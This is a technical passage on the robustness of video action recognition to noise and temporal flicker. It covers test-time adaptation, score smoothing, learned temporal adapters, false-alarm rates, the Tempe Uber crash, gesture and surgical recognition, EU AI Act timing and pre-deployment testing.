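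The last part of TeCo uses closely spaced frames. It reduces the sum of |x_t − x_{t−1}| over the clip, where x_t is the output of the early layers at time t, on the assumption that real scenes change smoothly and noise doesn't. A small attention module gives more weight to nearly still stretches. Zeng and colleagues' loss for action detection compares a damaged video with its clean version, whereas TeCo has no clean version and compares neighbouring moments.

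The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the 12 corruptions in Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C. Tent is an older method from image recognition that reduces entropy by changing only the normalisation layers. The rotation method trains the network on the test videos to recognise how far each one is rotated.

| Network and dataset | Clean video | Corrupted, no adaptation | Tent | Rotation | TeCo |
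|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Mini Kinetics | 66.0 | 51.6 | 55.6 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| 3D ResNet-18, Mini Kinetics | 61.7 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| TAM-ResNet-18, Mini Kinetics | 68.5 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| MViTv2-S, Mini Kinetics | 84.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-18, Mini SSV2 | 30.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 24.5 |
| 3D ResNet-18, Mini SSV2 | 52.2 | 39.3 | 39.9 | 41.5 | 45.7 |
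| TAM-ResNet-18, Mini SSV2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| MViTv2-S, Mini SSV2 | 56.8 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 48.5 |

TeCo raised the accuracy of the three convolutional networks by 4.5 to 9.2 points. Most of the gain came from the first two changes. Without the closely spaced frames, the 3D ResNet-18 reached 55.9% on Mini Kinetics, so the penalty on changes between frames added only 1.0 of the 7.5 points. On Mini SSV2, the penalty added 1.3 of the 6.4 points.

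With TeCo, the transformer MViTv2-S gained 2.2 points on Mini Kinetics but only 0.4 on Mini SSV2, where corruption had lowered its score by 8.7 points. It uses layer normalisation, which stores no statistics from training, so TeCo's first change has nothing to correct. Most current encoders are transformers, so the larger gains for ResNets may not apply to them.

The test setup also favours adaptation. Yi and colleagues adapted each network to one type of corruption at a time in one pass through the corrupted test videos, then froze it and measured its accuracy on the same videos. Most of the improvement came early, with the average accuracy of the 3D ResNet-18 on Mini Kinetics rising from 49.6% to 55.3% after 40 updates. At 32 videos per update, that is 1,280 videos, or about three and a half hours of footage if each lasts ten seconds. Footage from one fixed camera would be less varied than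 1,280 unrelated videos, and its corruption might change from fog to low light before the adaptation had finished.

Without adaptation, the 3D and TAM versions of ResNet-18, which are temporal models, kept more of their clean accuracy than the plain version, an image model that averages its results over frames. On Mini Kinetics, the plain version kept 78%, the 3D version 80% and the TAM version 82%. On Mini SSV2, the shares were 66%, 75% and 80%.

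Image models therefore don't seem more robust to corruption in general. But the averages cover 12 corruptions, and the order might be different under shot noise alone. Rankings can also change between studies. TAM kept the largest share of its accuracy among these three networks, but the smallest share in the 2021 benchmark, where it had a larger backbone and read twice as many frames.

### Smoothing the scores over time

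The simplest remedy leaves the network as it is and smooths its scores. An exponential moving average combines each new score s_t with the previous smoothed score:

smoothed_t = β·s_t + (1 − β)·smoothed_{t−1}.

Here β is the weight on the new frame. The system needs to store only one number per label. Older frames have weights of β(1 − β), β(1 − β)² and so on, and the squares of all the weights add up to β/(2 − β), which is the share of independent noise variance that remains after smoothing.

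With β = 0.2, the variance falls to a ninth, the same reduction as a plain average of nine frames. Smoothing also delays the response to real changes. If the clean score jumps from 0 to 1, the smoothed score after n new frames is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which reaches 0.59 after 4 frames and passes 0.9 after 11. The table gives the same calculation for other weights at 30 frames per second.

| Weight on the new frame | Noise variance left | Time to get halfway | Time to reach 90% |
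|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 frame (0.03 s) | 4 frames (0.13 s) |
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 4 frames (0.13 s) | 11 frames (0.37 s) |
| 0.1 | 1/19 | 7 frames (0.23 s) | 22 frames (0.73 s) |
| 0.05 | 1/39 | 14 frames (0.47 s) | 45 frames (1.5 s) |

Halving the remaining variance roughly doubles the delay. No choice of β avoids this, because including old frames both cancels noise and delays the score.

The delay before the label changes also depends on how confident the model was in the old label. Suppose "opening a door" leads "cleaning a window" by 1 point until the person starts cleaning, and then "cleaning a window" leads by 1. With β = 0.2, the smoothed label changes after 4 frames. If "opening a door" had led by 3 points, the change would take 7 frames. A movement that lasts only 3 frames, such as a quick tap, may never appear in the output, because the old label still has the higher smoothed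 score when the movement ends.

Like any average over frames, smoothing reduces flicker but does not remove noise shared across frames or the average ReLU shift. If noise makes a wrong label score highest on average, smoothing will make the system give that label more consistently.

A moving average also does much less for a model that reads overlapping clips, because successive scores share most of their noise. If a 32-frame clip's score is the average of its frame scores and the window moves one frame at a time, smoothing with β = 0.2 removes only about 14% of the noise variance and adds its own delay to the window's. With separate 32-frame clips, smoothing removes 89% of the variance, but 4 clips take 4.3 seconds and 11 take 11.7.

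Another option is to smooth the pixels before they reach the recognition network. Claus and van Gemert (2019), in *ViDeNN*, note that averaging successive frames works very well for still scenes but blurs motion. Their denoising network first cleans each frame separately and then combines three cleaned frames. When the part that combines frames had to do all the denoising, it did worse than the part that cleans single frames.

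Claus and van Gemert's work also illustrates why a denoiser needs realistic training noise. Networks trained only on Gaussian noise did poorly on a simulation of real camera noise, which depends on brightness. They made nearly clean low-light reference pictures by averaging 200 raw security-camera images of a still scene, which cuts the noise's standard deviation to about 7% of its value in a single image. They measured picture quality, not action recognition. A recogniser behind such a denoiser would receive less noise, but also some blur and some noise shared between neighbouring frames.

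### Adapters that learn when to smooth

A fixed β smooths a still wall and a moving hand by the same amount. The adapters of Dutson and colleagues set β separately for each feature and moment. The researchers freeze a trained image network and insert a moving average after some of its layers and after its output. A small control network compares the current and previous frames, along with the current and earlier features, and sets each β between 0 and 1. β can then be small where nothing moves and large where the scene changes. The adapters never use future frames, so they can run on live video.

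Some adapters can also follow movement. When a hand moves a few pixels to the right, its earlier features lie slightly to the left of its current position. These adapters can shift the features to the current position by taking a weighted average over a small neighbourhood of the earlier feature map, using weights that the control network computes. The size of the neighbourhood limits how much movement per frame they can follow.

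Training has to reward steady outputs without rewarding a model for repeating the same output on every frame. The loss adds the total distance of the outputs from the correct answers (the accuracy term) to λ times the total change between neighbouring outputs (the stability term). For a video of τ frames, Dutson and colleagues derive that the correct answers give the lowest possible loss if λ is below 1/2, and that repeating the first output throughout the video gives the lowest loss if λ is above τ − 1.

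Simple cases show where the bounds come from. If the distance between different labels is 1 and the true label is A in every frame except for one B in the middle, the correct labels incur a penalty of 2λ, for the change to B and back. Labelling every frame A incurs a penalty of 1, for the missed frame. The correct labels therefore have the smaller penalty only if λ is below 1/2.

The same limit holds for every sequence because of the triangle inequality. A wrong output can reduce the change between it and each of its two neighbours by at most the size of its error. It therefore lowers the stability term by at most 2λ times its error and raises the accuracy term by the full error. When λ is below 1/2, the increase is always larger than the reduction.

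The upper bound comes from a label change right after the first frame. If the true labels are one A followed by seven Bs, the correct answer has a penalty of λ and repeating A has a penalty of 7, so freezing has the lower penalty once λ exceeds 7. Between the bounds, the result depends on the video. If the label changes once, after four of the eight frames, freezing has a penalty of 4, so it has the lower penalty once λ exceeds 4.

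Dutson and colleagues trained on eight-frame snippets for image enhancement and denoising, and the outputs froze at λ = 8. They recommend keeping λ below 1/2, which guarantees that a perfect model cannot lower its training loss by becoming smoother than the truth, but an imperfect model can still become too smooth. The bounds also require a distance that comes from a norm, which excludes many common training losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

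### What the adapters achieved

In denoising, a fixed moving average inside the network made the results less accurate and less steady. The network predicts the noise and subtracts it. Because the noise is different in every frame, smoothing the prediction leaves more noise in the picture. The learned adapters avoided this by smoothing only features that change slowly.

On images with impulse noise, the adapters raised the quality of an enhancement network's output from 14.3 to 27.4 decibels, cutting the squared error to about a twentieth, and reduced the change between frames by 86%. Depth estimation, which predicts how far away each point is, is more like recognition than these tasks, which produce pictures. The table gives the average relative error in depth and the instability between frames, and lower is better for both.

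| Corruption | Depth error, without → with adapters | Instability, without → with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 0.070 → 0.070 | 9.89 → 4.73 |
| Missing frames | 0.065 → 0.050 | 14.17 → 4.91 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.052 → 0.057 | 7.76 → 4.75 |
| JPEG compression | 0.057 → 0.065 | 7.32 → 4.92 |
| Impulse noise | 0.047 → 0.056 | 6.83 → 4.98 |

The adapters made depth estimates steadier in all five cases, but less accurate in three. Under impulse noise, instability fell by 27% while the error rose by about a fifth. The adapters clearly improved accuracy only when frames were missing, which makes sense because earlier frames can fill in what a blank one lacks. Dutson and colleagues also had difficulty applying adapters trained on simulated depth videos to real footage, perhaps because real video contains slight noise and compression that the simulation lacks.

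Retraining the base network can improve picture quality more than adding adapters to a frozen one, though adapters can reduce instability more. On a denoising task with simulated rain, adapters alone raised picture quality from 21.4 to 28.6 decibels and cut instability from 151.8 to 57.9. Retraining alone raised quality to 32.2 decibels and cut instability to 70.8. Using both gave 32.6 decibels and an instability of 58.3, close to the better single-method result on each measure.

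Under extreme noise, the adapters that follow movement were about 6 decibels worse than the other methods on sequences of hundreds of frames, but the gap was smaller on shorter ones. Each smoothed feature depends on the one before it, so small errors can build up when a video runs longer than the eight frames used in training. Training on longer snippets at least partly fixed this. The source videos for this task ran at 240 frames per second, so eight frames last only a thirtieth of a second. At 30 frames per second, objects would move eight times as far between frames.

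Dutson and colleagues didn't test the adapters on action recognition. An image model that labels every frame could use them with little change, and a test could measure its accuracy, its flip rate and how long it takes to update its label after the action changes. The design is less obvious for a temporal model that reads overlapping clips, because the model processes the same frame several times, at a different position in each clip. An engineer would have to decide which earlier features to combine with the current ones.

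## What this means for safety-critical use

A camera system that detects falls, or a hand near a blade, makes thousands of decisions an hour, nearly all of them when nothing is wrong. An error rate that looks negligible in a benchmark can therefore produce frequent false alarms. The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only after several decisions agree, but this works well only if errors are independent, and errors on neighbouring frames are strongly correlated.

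### From a small error rate to frequent alarms

Suppose a hypothetical system makes 30 decisions per second, or 108,000 an hour, and wrongly reports danger in 0.1% of them. It would make 108 false reports of danger an hour, nearly two a minute.

The alarm could be set to sound only after five reports of danger in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that five particular decisions are all wrong is 0.001⁵, and the system would give about one false alarm in a million years.

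If false decisions come in runs, the rule helps far less. Suppose each false decision is followed by another with probability 0.9, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. A run then lasts ten decisions on average, so the 108 false decisions an hour form about 10.8 runs. A run reaches the five decisions needed for an alarm with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which leaves about 7 false alarms an hour.

| Decisions that must agree | Wait after the first one | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, errors in runs |
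|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 108 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 0.13 s | almost none | 7.1 |
| 30 | 0.97 s | almost none | 0.5 |
| 60 | 1.97 s | almost none | 0.02 |

In a home where someone falls once a month, 7 false alarms an hour would mean about 5,000 for each real fall, so people would switch the system off.

Longer waits also cause missed events, and noise makes this much worse. Suppose a dangerous movement lasts half a second, or 15 decisions, and the system recognises it in each decision independently with probability 0.9. It will then recognise the movement five times in a row in 97% of such events. If noise lowers the probability to 0.6, this falls to 37%. A rule tuned on clean video can fail on most events in the dark, even though most of the model's individual decisions are still correct.

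### The Tempe collision

Labels that keep changing can also disrupt a system internally before any alarm sounds. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed. The case involved object tracking, mostly by lidar (which measures distance with laser light), rather than action recognition.

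The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then changed its label for her several times.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between standing still and the next lane |
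| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software combined an object's label with its earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded those positions each time the label changed. Without them, it could not measure the object's movement, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software detected that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

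A steady label might not have been enough for the software to predict her path correctly. Whenever it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles there normally do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A low flip rate likewise doesn't show that the labels are correct. The NTSB doesn't attribute the label changes to sensor noise, and the software reported no sensor faults. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which makes an occasional flip much less harmful.

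When the software detected an emergency, it also delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres in that second, and the operator got no warning until the second was over. The software then began only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out hard braking when this could lessen a collision but not prevent it.

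Uber's system had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A separate safeguard can therefore help more than making the main system wait longer, if the two don't fail for the same reason.

### The person who is supposed to take over

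The last safeguard in the Tempe car was its operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did, and it had removed the second operator from its cars. After the crash it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

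Action recognition could also be used to monitor drivers, and flicker could disable such a monitor in much the same way as it disabled the path prediction. Suppose a monitor warns the driver after 3 seconds of unbroken "looking down" labels, at 30 labels per second. If 1% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another, a 3-second glance has about a 60% chance of containing at least one wrong label, which resets the timer. A simple fix is to warn when, say, 80% of the labels in the last 3 seconds are "looking down". Like Uber's revised software, this rule keeps the earlier history when a label changes.

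### Recognising a traffic officer's signals

A traffic officer's signals can override the lights, so an automated car has to recognise them from live video. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes a recogniser for eight Chinese police signals, with a ninth class for no signal. Existing software first estimates the position of 17 body joints in each frame and gives a confidence for each joint. The recogniser then reads 32 frames at a time (about 2.1 seconds) and gives less weight to joints with low confidence. It uses no future frames.

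The new design labels 93.3% of these windows correctly on clean video. Its macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses and counts every class equally, is 91.7%. Under seven kinds of corruption, its macro-F1 averaged 91.5%, 91.2% and 90.2% at the three severities tested. This small drop doesn't establish that the design tolerates noisy video, because Li, Gao and Fu corrupted the joint positions and colour measurements after the software had processed the picture. The test therefore leaves out the step that noisy pixels would affect first. An ordinary temporal convolutional network with the same kind of calibration averaged 90.3% on the corrupted data, against 91.0% for the new design.

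A smaller test degraded the images themselves, using 600 frames from each of three videos, which is two minutes of footage. Macro-F1 was 81.0% in simulated low light and 88.0% with motion blur. There is no separate score for the undegraded frames of those three videos, so the size of the loss is unknown. Neither this test nor the larger one added pixel noise, so the recogniser's performance on grainy night footage is also unknown.

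The recogniser also withholds a label unless its confidence is above a threshold and, optionally, several predictions in a row agree. In an earlier version of the network, this kind of stabilisation cut label switches from 1.6 per second to 0.00 and raised the average delay from 0.09 to 0.17 seconds. The zero presumably leaves out the switches needed when the officer gives a new signal. The delay excludes the time needed to decode the video, find the joints and move the car.

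Skipping uncertain windows reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. If the recogniser labels every window, 6.7% of its labels are wrong. If it skips the least certain tenth, 3.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. At 3.75 windows per second, that would leave about 380 wrong labels an hour instead of 900. Many of these probably fall close together, when the officer's arms are moving between signals.

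The type of error matters most. Training penalised the network for confusing "stop" with a signal to move, and its most common mistake on "stop" is now to label it "no signal", which happens in 8.5% of windows. Li, Gao and Fu regard this as the less dangerous error, which is true if the car treats "no signal" as a reason for caution. If the car goes back to obeying a green light, "no signal" has the same effect as "go", which is the mistake the training was meant to prevent.

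### Recognising tissue during surgery

Keyhole surgery on the abdomen often starts with an optical trocar, a hollow instrument with a camera inside that the surgeon pushes through the abdominal wall. Pushing too far can injure blood vessels or the bowel. In *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026) tested software that divides the circular view into 28 sectors and gives each sector one of nine tissue labels. On 71 recordings, they measured, among other things, when each sector first showed the peritoneum (the lining of the abdominal cavity) or something deeper.

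Their basic classifier labels each frame separately, mainly from its colours. They then added several methods that use information across time. Learned smoothing combines the classifier's scores from before and after each moment. A hidden Markov model assumes that a label usually persists and can change only to a neighbouring layer, and its strict version never allows a step back. The full pipeline combines smoothing, a less strict hidden Markov model and agreement between neighbouring sectors. The table gives averages over five test groups.

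| Method | Accuracy | Label changes per sector per minute | Deep tissue reported too early | Deep tissue missed | Median timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame alone | 60% | 66.2 | 83% | 1% | 15.6 s |
| Learned smoothing | 62% | 43.0 | 67% | 3% | 7.0 s |
| Full pipeline | 65% | 19.5 | 44% | 5% | 2.5 s |
| Strict hidden Markov model | 62% | 6.1 | 23% | 16% | 0.7 s |

Labelling each frame alone gives so many early reports because a single wrong label is enough to trigger one. The software labels about six frames per second. If 1% of labels wrongly indicated deep tissue, independently of one another, a minute of video would have a 97% chance of containing at least one such label. Temporal constraints remove many of these isolated errors, but they also remove some real transitions. The strict model changes its labels least and has the smallest timing error, but it misses nearly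 one transition in six and is hardly more accurate than labelling each frame alone.

The best method depends on how the surgeon uses the output. A surgeon would learn to ignore warnings that often come early, but would get no warning if the method missed a transition. Accuracy varies by only five points across the table, so it isn't enough to choose a method.

The figures also make live use look easier than it is. To label a given moment, the full pipeline needs video recorded after it, up to about five seconds later for the learned smoothing alone, so it can't guide a surgeon during the operation. The classifier relies on simple colour measurements, and Athreya and colleagues tested ordinary recordings with no added noise. Their results therefore show the drawbacks of suppressing flicker, but not how much flicker a current video encoder would produce.

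Smoothing can make a system's predictions steadier but its confidence nearly meaningless, which matters for any system that uses confidence to decide when to withhold a prediction. Athreya and colleagues calculated how much they would have to soften each method's probabilities to fit the results best. They divided the logarithms of the probabilities by a number, which was about 1.5 for the basic classifier and about 70 for the strict model. In a choice between two labels, dividing by 70 turns a stated confidence of 99.99% into 53%. The strict model is probably so overconfident because it treats successive frames as separate pieces of evidence when they largely repeat one another.

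### Which uses the EU counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act's article on robustness covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its high-risk duties, including that article. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was due to take effect three days later. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

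Tech Jacks Solutions lists employment, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. For products, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component", a term the amendment narrows. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only for convenience, user assistance, automation or efficiency don't qualify, even inside a regulated product. The table gives an interpretation of how these criteria apply to action recognition, not a legal ruling.

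| Use of action recognition | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a surgeon about deep tissue | probably | its purpose is to prevent injury, and it would probably be part of a medical device |
| Stopping a machine when a hand reaches in | probably a safety function | the amendment also changes the EU's machinery regulation, so the maker has to check both laws |
| Rating workers by how they move | probably | employment |
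| Flagging suspected cheating in an exam | probably | education |
| Calling for help after a fall at home | depends | it has a safety purpose, but the product also has to fall under a listed law or use |
| Opening a car boot with a foot movement | probably not | convenience |
| Finding goals in football videos | no | no safety purpose or listed use |

The provider determines the intended purpose, so two companies could sell the same network under different duties, one to detect falls and the other to count exercises, even though noise would affect both equally. The EU regulates road vehicles mainly through separate vehicle-approval rules, so a vehicle system that recognises police signals would have to meet the requirements set there.

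The law also doesn't yet provide a ready-made test. According to the amendment's recitals, compliance has been harder than expected partly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that are meant to show providers how to comply. Until suitable standards exist, manufacturers have to design much of the test themselves.

### What a test before deployment should contain

The noise should come from the actual camera, with its denoising and compression switched on. An engineer can film a still scene at each light level the system will meet and follow each pixel over a few hundred frames. The pixel's variance over time, σ², gives the strength of the changing noise. If D is the variance of the difference between two frames, rearranging the earlier formula for frame differences gives the correlation between their noise:

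ρ = 1 − D / (2σ²).

Suppose the noise variance σ² is 64. If the difference in noise between neighbouring frames also has a variance D of 64, the noise correlation ρ is 0.5. If D is 122 for frames that are eight apart, ρ is about 0.05. Tests of a model that samples every eighth frame should use the value of about 0.05. Averaging frames of a uniformly lit surface reveals the fixed-pattern noise.

The engineer can then add noise of the measured strength to clean test clips in three ways: drawn afresh for each frame, shared by all frames in a clip, or correlated between frames as measured. The third shows what to expect in use. Comparing the first two helps show whether flicker causes a failure.

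Evaluations should report accuracy separately for each light level and each important action. If a system scores 92%, 91%, 88%, 75% and 34% at five levels of noise, its 76% average hides that it is useless in the dark. Measured light levels are also more helpful than a benchmark's noise levels of 1 to 5, because they can become limits on use, such as a minimum room brightness.

Reports should give the flip rate with the interval between decisions, but false alarms per hour are more useful to a buyer. Measuring them requires running the complete system, including its waiting rule, on long recordings in which nothing dangerous happens. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. An engineer therefore needs about 300 hours without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per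 100 hours. The recordings should cover many days and places, because when errors come in bursts, one long night is much less informative than its length suggests. Measuring how often one error follows another is also useful, because the benefit of any waiting rule depends on it.

Evaluations should measure delay from the start of the real event to the system's response, and the slowest cases matter more than the average. Smoothing, clip length and computing time all add to the delay. Evaluations should also report missed events alongside the delay. A missed event has no response time, so a system that misses all the slow cases can appear faster than one that eventually catches them.

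Hours of ordinary use can't replace deliberate tests of rare situations. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the collision. A simple test would have been to insert false label changes into the tracking software and check whether its predictions remained accurate. The same test works for any system that acts on a stream of action labels, and it doesn't require noisy video.

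Finally, the system has to detect when its input is too poor to support an answer. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) studies software that detects whether a hand is touching, holding or releasing an object, and proposes labelling a result "unknown" when the evidence is poor. Under severe degradation, the accuracy of the final interpretation fell from 0.89 to 0.58. Under moderate degradation, it was 0.74 when the software weighted its evidence by confidence and 0.64 when it didn't. The degradation included blur, hidden objects, missing frames and errors in locating objects, but not pixel noise.

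To test whether the system refuses to label video it can't classify reliably, testers should include video that nobody could interpret, such as footage from a covered lens or with extreme noise, and count how often the system still gives a label. They should plot the error rate against the share of cases that the system answers, and check the confidence scores after smoothing, not before. Confidence alone is a weak safeguard, because heavy noise can push a network towards the same label for nearly every video. A simple measurement of noise in the still parts of the picture doesn't depend on the network, so it can trigger a refusal even when the network gives a wrong label with high confidence.

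The system also has to distinguish "unknown" from "nothing is happening" in its output, and respond safely when the answer is "unknown". A machine can stop, but a car at speed can't simply stop in its lane. Handing over to a person works only if that person is watching, so the test should measure whether real operators still are after hours of uneventful work.
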